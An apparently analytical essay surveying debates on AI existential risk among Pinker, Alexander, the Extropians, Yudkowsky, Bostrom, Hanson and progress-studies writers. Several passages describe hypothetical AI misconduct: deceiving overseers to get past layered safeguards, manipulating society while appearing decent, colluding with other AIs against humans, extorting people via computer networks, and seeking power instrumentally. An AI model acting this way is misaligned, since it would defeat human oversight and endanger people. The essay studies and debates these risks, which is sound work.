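Pinker's argument about motivation has changed little since 2018. In the 2022 exchange with Aaronson, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers of the Alignment Forum's copy of that debate were dismayed, and one who called himself a huge fan of Pinker's books was saddened that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence. Their complaint was fair, since Bostrom argues that an AI would seek power as a means to other goals, much as a company tries to control its suppliers without having evolved a drive to dominate.

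Pinker would do better to attack instrumental convergence directly, as Arepo (2026), a member of the AI-safety community, does in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo calls the concept so unclear that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo argues, it describes the behaviour of actual AI poorly, and its advocates rely on it too heavily, including to explain an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument for instrumental convergence starts with a system that pursues one goal as thoroughly as possible, which a language model that answers a question and stops may not resemble at all. But companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for long periods, and the more persistently an agent pursues its goal, the better the argument fits it. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, proposes replacing the concept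 with something closer to the evidence, which would leave open how dangerous such agents are.

Hollis Robbins' (2026) *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, judges the exchange between Alexander and Pinker like a boxing match. In Robbins' telling, Alexander holds that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, because it draws the wrong general lesson from training or finds a shortcut to reward. Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people make as a safeguard against an apocalypse. A reader of Human Progress' newsletter similarly asked why a superintelligence would destroy the people who maintain its hardware.

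Pinker's insurance lasts only as long as the machines depend on people. In the *AI 2027* ending that he quotes, the machines cover "the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels" for about three months before they kill anyone, so they no longer need human workers. Pinker could answer that people would have to let them do it. According to Robbins, Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. That is easy to imagine if each step is profitable, but people could see it happening by tracking how much of chip-making, power generation and repair runs without human labour. As that share grew, the machines' dependence on people would offer less protection.

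Being needed protects people from extermination better than it protects them from subjection. Kings have always depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. Similarly, an AI that needed human technicians could still permanently disempower everyone.

### What a probability of doom is worth

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that a betting market gives Marco Rubio worse odds of winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Robbins reports that Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". The economist and broadcaster Tim Harford (2026) is nearly as dismissive in *The problem with P(doom)*. When the many strands of the question become vexing, he asks, "why not just make up a number" and give it a name?

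Alexander's number lacks the checks that apply to the market's odds on Rubio. Bettors lose money if they are wrong, and the Republican convention will settle the matter. Many of them have bet on earlier elections, so others can judge their accuracy, whereas nobody has a track record at predicting human extinction.

People who refuse to put a figure on the risk from AI still have to judge how large it is. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety has to rank the danger against others, even if nobody writes down a percentage. When Pinker calls most of the scenarios preposterous, he too is making a claim about probability, and he has no more data on human extinction than Alexander does. Robbins' satire, which mostly favours Pinker, gives Alexander a point for defending calculation as such.

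Pinker has a better objection to how people estimate the risk. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he complained that believers in the threat build "a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another, each of which makes the conclusion less likely. Their best reply is that several chains may lead to disaster. Ten independent chains with a 1% chance each would together carry a risk of nearly 10%. But the chains aren't independent, because nearly all of them assume that AI will far exceed human ability and that people will fail to control it. A mistake about either assumption would affect all the chains that share it.

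Alexander also cites specialists' opinions. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the worry isn't a sales pitch or confined to a few bloggers, but much weaker evidence that 10% is about right, because knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting how societies will respond to them.

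Forecasters can at least earn some credibility by predicting the earlier steps correctly. Pinker teases *AI 2027* because its most likely year was only about six weeks away when he wrote, although in the scenario he quotes, AI doesn't kill everyone until the middle of 2030. People can compare the scenario's earlier years with what happens. By the same standard, Alexander has so far judged the progress of language models better than Pinker has. That is a reason to trust him more on how capable AI will become, but less of a reason to trust him on whether capable AI would kill anyone.

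### The costs of alarm

Pinker has argued since 2018 that warnings can do damage and that false alarms may even be disastrous. In *Enlightenment Now* he blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a mythical "missile gap", and noted that an uncertain threat of nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also argues that imaginary dangers draw limited money and attention away from real ones, and that people who constantly hear that humanity is doomed may stop trying to help. The subtitle of his 2026 letter says that "the dangers of AI are real" but that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

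Freitas-Groff agreed that resources matter, but pointed out that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, since money spent on the danger isn't wasted if the danger is serious. He also wrote that the many failed predictions of the past don't justify dismissing every new one. The example of Iraq likewise assumes that this alarm is false, which is the point in dispute, since everyone agrees that false alarms are bad.

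Pinker supported the claim about despair with a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim and "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Torres quotes the passage in the second part of the critique and calls it misleading. The result is only a correlation, and people who are already gloomy may be readier to agree with both statements. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, also reported that almost 80% of all respondents thought people must transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. Many people can feel both despair and a need to act, so the survey doesn't show that warnings make them give up.

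A different kind of harm seems more likely with AI. Arepo suggests that predictions of machine takeover may have encouraged warlike and nationalistic feeling. Fear of AI was also among the motives for founding both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Coxon is right that the two are racing to superintelligence, fear of superintelligence has hastened its development. But the same fear has produced most of the research on how to prevent a loss of control, and nobody knows what the companies would have built, or how carefully, if no one had been afraid.

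### Common ground between Pinker and Alexander

On policy, Pinker and Alexander disagree less than the tone of their letters suggests. According to Robbins, both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes liability and payment for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Pinker also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", so he doesn't assume that every developer will attend to safety without being pushed.

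Their preferred measures follow from what each expects to go wrong. Liability works when harm is limited and a court can assign it to someone, as with nearly every technology in Pinker's graphs. Limits on computing power would take effect before the harm, but they would also delay whatever good the larger systems could do. Alexander's opposition to a ban is also conditional. Robbins reports that he sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than human ones.

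They disagree over whether AI systems could suffer. According to Robbins, Pinker called concern for a machine's suffering "depraved", while Alexander cites evidence of a "pain vector" inside a model and compares the doubters to surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic. Neither view implies anything about the risk of extinction, but people who thought a system could suffer might hesitate longer before switching it off.

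### Ridley, Roser and the rest of the tradition

Matt Ridley has long been Pinker's ally in the argument about progress. They debated Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, arguing that humankind's best days lie ahead. Ridley's main contribution to the question of AI is a theory of where human ability comes from. In *The Rational Optimist* he argued that no single person knows how to make a computer mouse. Oil workers, chemists, designers and factory hands each know a part, and exchange combines their knowledge. He pointed to Tasmania, whose people lost technologies such as bone tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia about 10,000 years ago. They were as intelligent as their ancestors, but there were too few of them to maintain every skill.

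If Ridley is right that a brilliant mind achieves little in isolation, a lone superintelligence is unlikely to outwit the world from a single computer. This supports Pinker's view of intelligence. But AI systems can also specialise and exchange ideas. Millions of copies of a model could share a discovery almost at once, without the years of teaching that people need to pass on a craft. Ridley's theory therefore makes a society of machines seem more formidable than one machine, and it gives no reason to think that people would remain central to the exchange.

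Ridley's views on regulation are closer to those of a sceptical optimist. In *How Innovation Works* (2020), he described innovation as a gradual process of trial and error that thrives on freedom, and he criticised the precautionary principle for holding new technologies to a higher standard than old ones. Yet he takes some technological disasters seriously. *Viral* (2021), which he wrote with the biologist Alina Chan, argued that the Covid-19 pandemic might have begun with a laboratory accident. Trial and error is a good way to improve a steam engine, but one error in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses can kill millions of people, so anyone who favours trial and error has to ask how much harm the worst error could do.

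Max Roser, the economist who founded Our World in Data, is a concerned optimist who uses the same kind of evidence as Pinker. His site has done as much as anyone to publicise falling poverty and child mortality. In a December 2022 essay on the site, he wrote that AI is transforming the world and that "it is on all of us to make sure that it goes well". He treated the escape of a powerful AI from human control as one of the main risks. He feared that such an AI would harm people through the way it pursued the goal they gave it, not that it would wake up and turn malicious. He thought that too few people were working on the problem or had a say in how it was solved.

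Roser and Pinker draw different lessons from the same graphs. Pinker sees a long record of engineers making dangerous things safe, and expects them to do the same with AI. Roser stresses that child mortality fell because people recognised a terrible problem and worked on it, so the decline is no reason to expect that people will solve a problem they have decided in advance doesn't exist. His reading fits Pinker's own view that progress isn't guaranteed.

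Pinker's admirers are divided too. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson had "a lot of praise" for the book, parts of which Pinker had discussed with him while writing it. In 2022, the year he and Pinker argued about GPT-3, Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He and Alexander share Pinker's respect for data and belief in progress, but they gave more weight than he did to the recent, rapid improvement of AI.

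## Transhumanists: how one community split into opposed camps

Transhumanists have taken the idea of superintelligence for granted for more than 30 years, whereas Steven Pinker thinks it is confused. In the early 1990s, some transhumanists began planning on an email list for a future without ageing, poverty or involuntary death. A few members of that list later led the opposition to building superintelligence. Others now argue that failing to build it would be the worse disaster.

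### The Extropians

Max More, an English philosopher who had moved to California, started the Extropy Institute with a fellow graduate student and no money, as he recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress. "Extropy" was their word for intelligence, vitality and growth, the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described a "lifestyle futurism" with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"). Some members took new names, including More, who had been Max O'Connor.

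In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology, and spontaneous order, which meant free markets and as little central control as possible. He attacked environmentalists for "irresponsible doomsday predictions" and put Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* among the first ten books on the reading list. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but not if caution meant holding progress back.

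Members of the extropians mailing list included Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, the designer Natasha Vita-More and the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 2,000 people wrote 130,000 messages in roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*.

Worries about AI are older than the Extropians, although *The AI Doomers*, from the podcast The Last Invention, traces the whole of today's debate about AI risk to them. Muehlhauser (2012) begins a timeline of such ideas in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler urged people to give up machines before machines could replace them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years and wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge called this the Singularity because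 nobody could foresee what lay beyond it. The Extropians inherited the idea, but few people before them had argued about it so persistently or tried to work out what to do.

### AI danger on the list in 1996

The list moved to a new server in July 1996, and its messages began to appear in a public archive. About a month later, in a thread called "Thinking about the future", members were discussing whether AI could wipe out humanity.

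More was among those who warned that superintelligent machines with no regard for human interests could put people at risk. In a message that Hanson (1996) quoted on 26 August, he wrote that he expected such machines to arrive before good robots, so they might still need people for physical work. But they could live in the computer networks people depended on, and use that position for extortion. He therefore wanted researchers to attend to the values and motivations they built into them. Sandberg (1996) agreed, but warned that values "might be hard to code". He had written the day before that a flexible AI would probably change whatever goals its makers gave it.

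Hanson thought More was worrying about the wrong thing. He pointed out that the United States isn't usually at war with Mexico, but that this has little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Armies deter attacks, laws deter crime, and people need each other. AIs that owned property and had allies would have similar reasons to behave. Hanson wrote a few days later that if one became violent anyway, people would "hunt it down and kill it".

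Bostrom (1996), then at the London School of Economics, replied on 3 September that this would work only for a moderately clever machine. An AI a million times faster than a human brain might appear perfectly decent while manipulating society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable. If there were only one such AI and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Dan Clemmensen (1996), another member, thought it would need only weeks, because it could quickly make itself more intelligent. He added that even without malice, it would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had the goal of actively preserving humanity.

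Hanson conceded that one hostile super-AI far ahead of the rest of the world would have everyone at its mercy. But he expected no AI to be far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other". Bostrom answered the next day with two objections. A machine that improved its own design might set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described, and win the contest before anyone else knew it had begun. And if its discoveries did spread, the later AIs would be its offspring, and might inherit its values and reach a "tacit consensus" against humans.

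Bostrom's second objection is still a problem for anyone who relies on AIs to watch one another. Rival companies' systems may have different owners but similar training, and copies of one model have nearly everything in common. Hanson's AI police would need some reason to side with people. His answer, that they would share in human institutions, is plausible as long as those institutions remain useful to them.

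### Bill Joy's warning and the replies

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a much larger audience with his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products could copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials. He proposed that people stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for Yudkowsky's institute, later cited him among the early authors who saw that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous.

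More replied that no government could enforce relinquishment worldwide, and that it would leave people with diseases the technology might cure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose conversation with Joy had prompted the essay, accepted many of the dangers but argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave responsible scientists without the means to build defences. Yudkowsky used similar arguments at the time. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he wrote that technophiles had been more or less right about the harm done by regulation, although he had come to think their hopes for science and private industry were just as mistaken.

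These replies are about the downsides of a ban and whether it could work. Someone can accept all of them and still think Joy was right about the danger.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky came to AI from Simon's side of the argument over resources. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. Pournelle was answering Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet with Simon, and others who predicted famine. Yudkowsky grew up seeing scientists and engineers as pitted against the sort of people who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines.

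In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky told the Extropians about his new web page on the Singularity. In *Sites*, he summed up the page's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Yudkowsky soon accepted that building superintelligence might kill everyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical but no longer sure that they wouldn't take people apart "for spare atoms". He supported building them anyway, and said that his dedication would hardly change if the relevant probabilities varied between 0% and 90%. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died, and that it might not be so terrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

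Yudkowsky already feared extinction from nanotechnology. In 1997 or 1998 he had heard fellow technophiles argue that defence against it would be easy, and had noticed that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. This gave him another reason to want AI soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before a nanotechnological war. The plan included opposing any attempt to regulate AI, or evading the rules if they passed. In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build such an AI.

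His confidence rested on an argument that he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored. If life does have a meaning, people need a superintelligence to find it, because they have failed to agree on what it is. By this reasoning, anyone who objects that the machine would exterminate humanity must believe either that extermination is right or that nothing is right.

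The argument works only if a superintelligence that discovered what was right would also do it. Yudkowsky had assumed this without noticing. He thought of "should" as something that would compel any mind that understood it, which is close to the view Bostrom later rejected in his orthogonality thesis. Bostrom had considered the same idea in 1996, when he listed "moral convergence" among the possible causes of a hostile AI and asked whether people should perhaps let such an AI kill them if it had seen the truth.

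Yudkowsky gave up the premise in stages. Around 2000 he began to study how to give an AI a morality, at first as a backup plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) proposed a design for a benevolent machine, but he still wanted to start programming as soon as he had the money. By his account in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he didn't understand what his 1997 plans would have done until late 2002. He had been treating the future as indestructible, and wrote that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" when he realised that even a careful and well-meaning project could kill everyone.

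He wrote that account about six years later. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final stage in 2003. Messages from the time support the general outline. By December 2004, in a reply to another AI researcher, Yudkowsky was calling his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. He said he was planning to prevent an AI from turning the solar system into paper clips.

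Yudkowsky changed his mind because he changed his view of what morality is. He had no experimental evidence, since nobody had an AI remotely like the one he imagined. His new view removed his reason for thinking a superintelligence would be good, but it didn't show that one would be deadly. That conclusion also depended on his claim that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. His critics can answer that developers don't choose goals at random, and that a system trained on human writing starts much closer to compatible goals. Whether it ends up close enough depends on how training works, and his early mistake about morality doesn't settle that.

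### Bostrom and the study of existential risk

Bostrom warned about AI in 1996 and had no comparable conversion. Two years later, he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to be more academic and less libertarian than the Extropy Institute. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that machines might well match human intelligence within half a century, and told philosophers to start thinking about it. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, by 2001 he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future.

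Nick Bostrom published his 2002 paper on existential risks in the transhumanist association's journal. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the subject became an academic field, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide public. He counted a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as a catastrophe, so his definition could also cover a permanent ban on AI, if people could never develop much further without it. He therefore had reason to want superintelligence built eventually and safely.

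### More's proactionary principle

In 2004, More proposed the proactionary principle in opposition to the precautionary principle, which he called "disastrous" in a comment on Roots of Progress. In its strong forms, the precautionary principle says that a new technology should be held back until its makers have shown that it is safe. More objected that this counts the harm a technology might do but leaves out the harm people suffer without it.

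His principle starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Under it, they should use scientific evidence instead of popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

Yudkowsky has applied the same reasoning to drug approval. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cited an estimate that slow approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but causes at least 20,000 by delaying good ones. Few people notice the second group, because nobody can identify the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

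More applies this to AI using the example of ageing. Roughly 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. If advanced AI could cure those diseases, each year of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. Delay is therefore not a safe default, and anyone who proposes it should say how many deaths it would cause. But the comparison with extinction depends on how long the delay is. A ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of the people AI would have saved in that time, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

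The proactionary principle gives no clear guidance on the risk of extinction from AI. Max More's text gives priority to threats that are more certain, which counts against acting on a speculative argument. It also gives priority to irreversible harm, which counts in favour of acting to prevent extinction. Anyone using the principle to argue against AI alarm must therefore also judge that catastrophe is unlikely or that restrictions wouldn't make it less likely, and neither judgement can come from the principle itself. More himself once took the danger seriously enough to tell researchers to pay attention to their machines' values.

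### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the 1996 quarrel in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky's institute published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" stands for the sound of an AI taking off. Both expected machines to surpass people, but they disagreed about whether a single project could go from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world within days or weeks.

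Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of tools that are good at improving one another, keep every improvement secret, and then suddenly enter and take over one industry after another. He thought investors would be right to doubt the plan, because one company's private tools would have to improve faster than everything the rest of the economy could make and sell. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped in the 1960s that his team would use its computer tools to build better tools, and so on. The tools were brilliant, but other people copied them and Engelbart's team never got far ahead.

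Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because a mouse helped engineers work faster but didn't improve the brains that designed the next tool. An AI that rewrote itself would also improve the designer. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behaviour depended on how many more atoms split, on average, because of each atom that split. At an average of 0.9994, a reaction dies out after about 1,700 splittings for each one that started it, while at 1.0006 it keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought an AI's self-improvement might cross a similar threshold, so that a small advance in design could have an enormous effect.

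Hanson could accept the mathematics, since economic growth is already a process in which improvements lead to more improvements. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under modern industry, and he thought machine intelligence could cut this to weeks or months. But the earlier jumps spread, as when Britain industrialised first and its neighbours bought or copied its machines. So the question was whether one project could keep such a process going without everyone else's discoveries.

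In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute easier to test. He proposed that each side draw a curve showing how much ability it expects a mind to gain by using the ability it already has to improve itself. People could then check the curves against the evolution of the human brain, progress in computer chips and the history of chess programs. The proposal was sensible, although brains and chess may be a poor guide to a machine that can do AI research.

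So far the number of competitors fits Hanson's view. Jacob Coxon described OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a race, which suggests that neither is far ahead of the other. Yudkowsky did better on where progress would come from. Hanson expected it to come mainly from many separate pieces of knowledge and specialised tools that companies would trade, but general training methods have given single models a wide range of skills. Both men were arguing about what happens once AI can do the research that improves AI, and Paul Christiano thinks companies may be close to that. If he is right, even a lead of a few months could become very large.

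### The discussion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Peter Voss introduced them. He had written to the list in 1996 that people needed breakthroughs in ethics "before AI outsmarts us totally". The fullest account is Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp" and isn't persuaded by Yudkowsky.

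In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to evade AI regulation. He later argued that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone. He called today's language models black boxes because their makers can't inspect how they reach their answers. He now regards his own Friendly AI project as a failure. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would consider humanity's survival a success even if it took a conventional war.

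More answered that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AI could help. Other speakers defended the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, which combines several imperfect safeguards that have different weaknesses. They hoped for a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines. They also suggested that language models may only be tools for building a more transparent kind of AI, perhaps through rapid self-improvement.

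Those two hopes don't fit together well. Layers of safeguards are useful when people have time to find and repair the holes, and very rapid self-improvement would leave little time. The layers also need to have holes in different places, and a system that could deceive its human overseers might get past every layer that relied on human judgement.

Vita-More made the sharpest objection to perfect alignment. "We're all good people," she told the others, but "we're not aligned." Friends of 30 years still wanted different things, yet they coexisted. Hanson had explained in 1996 that people can do this because laws, armies and mutual need restrain them, whatever they feel about one another. Vita-More's example is therefore reassuring about AIs that remain roughly as powerful as people, but it is less relevant to an AI that nobody could restrain.

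Even so, the four still hold many of the views they shared on the list. None of them regards superintelligence as science fiction. On his website, Yudkowsky still recommends his essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", which argues that if life is good and death is bad, this is true at every age. He and More both want people to live much longer, but they disagree about whether AI will let them. The two sides also share the best-known image of the danger, the paper-clip machine that Bostrom made famous. Sandberg and Yudkowsky have each said that they may have invented it.

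### The technoprogressives

More and Yudkowsky both began as libertarians, but transhumanism also has a left wing. The sociologist James Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2004, calls his position technoprogressivism. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, an address to a London conference in September 2026, Hughes (2026) named existential risk from AI among the threats of the time, alongside climate change, the far right and the power of the very rich. He called technoprogressives "unapologetically techno-optimistic about human potential", but he rejected the belief that profit-driven progress corrects itself and blamed the left for abandoning technology to billionaires.

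His remedy is democratic control. Hughes (2026), in *IEET News*, lists making advanced AI a public utility among his policies, along with a universal basic income and research into extending life. Public ownership could reduce one cause of the danger, since a public body would have less reason to cut safety work to beat a competitor to market. Voters could also decide to develop AI slowly. But governments compete with each other too, and a publicly owned laboratory would still have to solve alignment.

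Hughes mainly asks whether "corporate monarchs" or democratic movements will control AI. The AI-risk argument adds the possibility that neither will. Someone who takes that possibility seriously might still support his programme, because a machine is easier to slow down or shut off if its owners answer to the public. But a fair distribution of AI's benefits would not be evidence that people could keep control of it.

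### Why the hopes and fears grew together

Transhumanists' greatest hopes, such as ending ageing and settling other planets, require very powerful AI. An AI that could redesign human cells could also destroy them, and one that could build cities in space might no longer need people on Earth. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool can dismiss both immortality and extinction. The Extropians took the prospect of immortality seriously, which made extinction harder for them to dismiss.

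A large enough hope for the future also makes caution and haste seem equally urgent. Max More thinks of the people who will die during a delay, while Nick Bostrom also thinks of everyone who might live afterwards. A delay of some decades would take away a small part of a future that lasted millions of years, but extinction would take away all of it. Two people can therefore want the same future and estimate the same risk of disaster, yet disagree about whether to hurry.

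The two camps may also differ in how far they trust intelligence. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects Yudkowsky's fear of AI with a mistrust of nature, and of intelligence on its own. The Extropians already mistrusted nature, which gives everyone a body that wears out, but they trusted intelligence to fix this. Yudkowsky kept their mistrust of nature and extended it to intelligence. He came to think that a superintelligence without the right goals would be as indifferent to people as a disease is, and much more capable of killing them.

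## Progress studies: growth first, with safety as part of progress

Max More counted the lives that would be lost if AI were delayed. The founders of progress studies also thought delay was harmful, but they came to that view through economic history. In 2018 Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *The Atlantic* that science was yielding less and less for the money spent on it. Collison calls the 2019 essay he wrote with Tyler Cowen partly a sequel to that article. Cowen had been writing about a slowdown since *The Great Stagnation* (2011), in which he argued that the United States had used up its easy sources of growth.

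Collison and Cowen complained that nobody studied progress as a whole. An excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) uses the example of finding and training talented students. Psychologists study tests, sociologists study networks and economists study where inventors grow up, but they may not attend the same conferences or work on shared problems.

Small differences in growth compound. Income per person rises about sevenfold in a century at 2% annual growth, but not quite threefold at 1%. The loss is hard to notice in any one year, so people who fear stagnation tend to be suspicious of any rule that slows innovation, even slightly.

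### Crawford's car

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, writes about the history of technology. In his 2021 post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, he tried to find out why he disagreed with people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of them worked on existential risk (XR).

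He compared human progress to a car trip. Both sides like the trip and would go faster if they were sure they wouldn't crash. People who worry about existential risk think the car is out of control and want better steering before anyone accelerates. The progress movement thinks the car is already slowing down, and considers steering necessary but secondary.

Crawford asked how much growth people focused on existential risk would give up for safety. He thought that if faster growth could end poverty a century sooner, failing to pursue it was close to a global catastrophe. He suspected these people of falling for "Pascal's Mugging", in which a tiny chance of affecting something enormous overrides every ordinary consideration. He also asked whether they thought new technology was good or bad by default, and what the moral and social progress they wanted would look like. Finally, he asked about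 the many others who wanted to slow progress down and the few who tried to sabotage it.

He thought that technology is good by default but that people should watch for specific dangers. He even accepted short moratoriums, which biologists had already used once or twice in genetic research.

### How people worried about extinction answered

Respondents told Crawford that hardly anyone wanted to stop progress in general. They disagreed with him about where an extra dollar would do the most good. One pointed out that about 2% of GDP already went to research and development, while almost nobody worked on existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested spending 0.1% of GDP on it, about what people spend on ice cream. That was roughly 1,000 times what was being spent. The respondent accepted that this argument would weaken as the field grew.

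Another respondent compared the progress movement to people on a road trip, and many effective altruists to people moving to a new city for good. People on a road trip have limited holiday, so they waste it if they drive too cautiously. People who are moving can take their time, because getting there matters much more than getting there early.

The car comparison overlooks people alive today, who don't have the millions of years that humanity may have to arrive. Crawford had some sympathy for "person-affecting" ethics, which gives weight to benefits for existing people but not to creating new people. He wrote that his preference for speed might change "if we already had immortality", and wondered whether this was the crux.

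Caring only about people alive now can't fully explain why someone would put growth first. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them on average, without counting anyone unborn. One respondent thought that work on AI and biological risks did more than the progress agenda even for people alive now. To put growth first, someone who cares only about them must also think that the danger is small or that nobody can do much about it.

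In response to Crawford's comparison with Pascal's mugging, a respondent guessed that AI safety researchers could together cut the risk by about three percentage points, which isn't tiny. Crawford said he had meant the effect of any particular programme. But a single experiment or campaign donation is also unlikely to change anything, and people don't call science and politics a mugging for that reason. Crawford's objection works better against arguments based on very long futures. Bostrom had calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Crawford asked whether a 0.001% cut would then be worth 10,000 years. One respondent said yes in the abstract, but that in practice nobody knows what such a small reduction looks like.

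Another paper used a simulation to try to determine whether progress is good on balance. The model assumed that very bad projects do more harm than equally extreme good ones do good. The result changed from negative to positive when the average quality of projects rose from 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations above neutral, and nobody knows the true average.

The most useful reply considered each technology separately. Faster progress in energy, farming and most of medicine has little effect on the risk of extinction, so the two sides have little to dispute there. Delay could help with engineered pathogens, because defences might be ready before the worst weapons were. Whether delay helps with AI depends on whether the world is getting better or worse at handling the transition, since alignment research might improve while relations between governments deteriorate. The respondent thought that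 funding alignment would achieve more than a diffuse effort to slow AI down. Crawford's car analogy treats progress as having a single speed, but much of the dispute disappears once people can choose which technologies to speed up.

### The dialogue with Clara Collier

Crawford took up that point three years later in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a June 2024 dialogue with Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk. "There is not a single dial of progress," he wrote. He agreed that society can and should steer which technologies people create. But he had heard people advocate steering in the abstract much more than analyze what to do in particular fields, and he feared that without such analysis the advocacy would turn into calls for a halt.

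Collier recalled that when Bostrom introduced the idea of steering technology, he thought people might have to build advanced AI faster to protect themselves against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as a sign of how hard the future is to predict. He is right, but the example should also trouble people who confidently predict that AI will be safe.

They differed more over probabilities. Crawford said that his side would often refuse to give a figure for p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, because there were too many "unknown unknowns". Collier also had doubts about p(doom), partly because some people use it to mean extinction and others use it to mean a future in which AI overlords keep humans on Earth as if in a nature reserve. But she didn't accept that the question was unknowable. Most of the arguments are based on existing technology and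 cover the coming years or decades. Anyone who says such forecasts are impossible, she argued, must also say that nobody can tell whether to expect an imminent singularity or centuries of business as usual. Crawford makes forecasts himself, for example that some proposed rules would lead to regulatory overreach, so he can't object to all forecasting.

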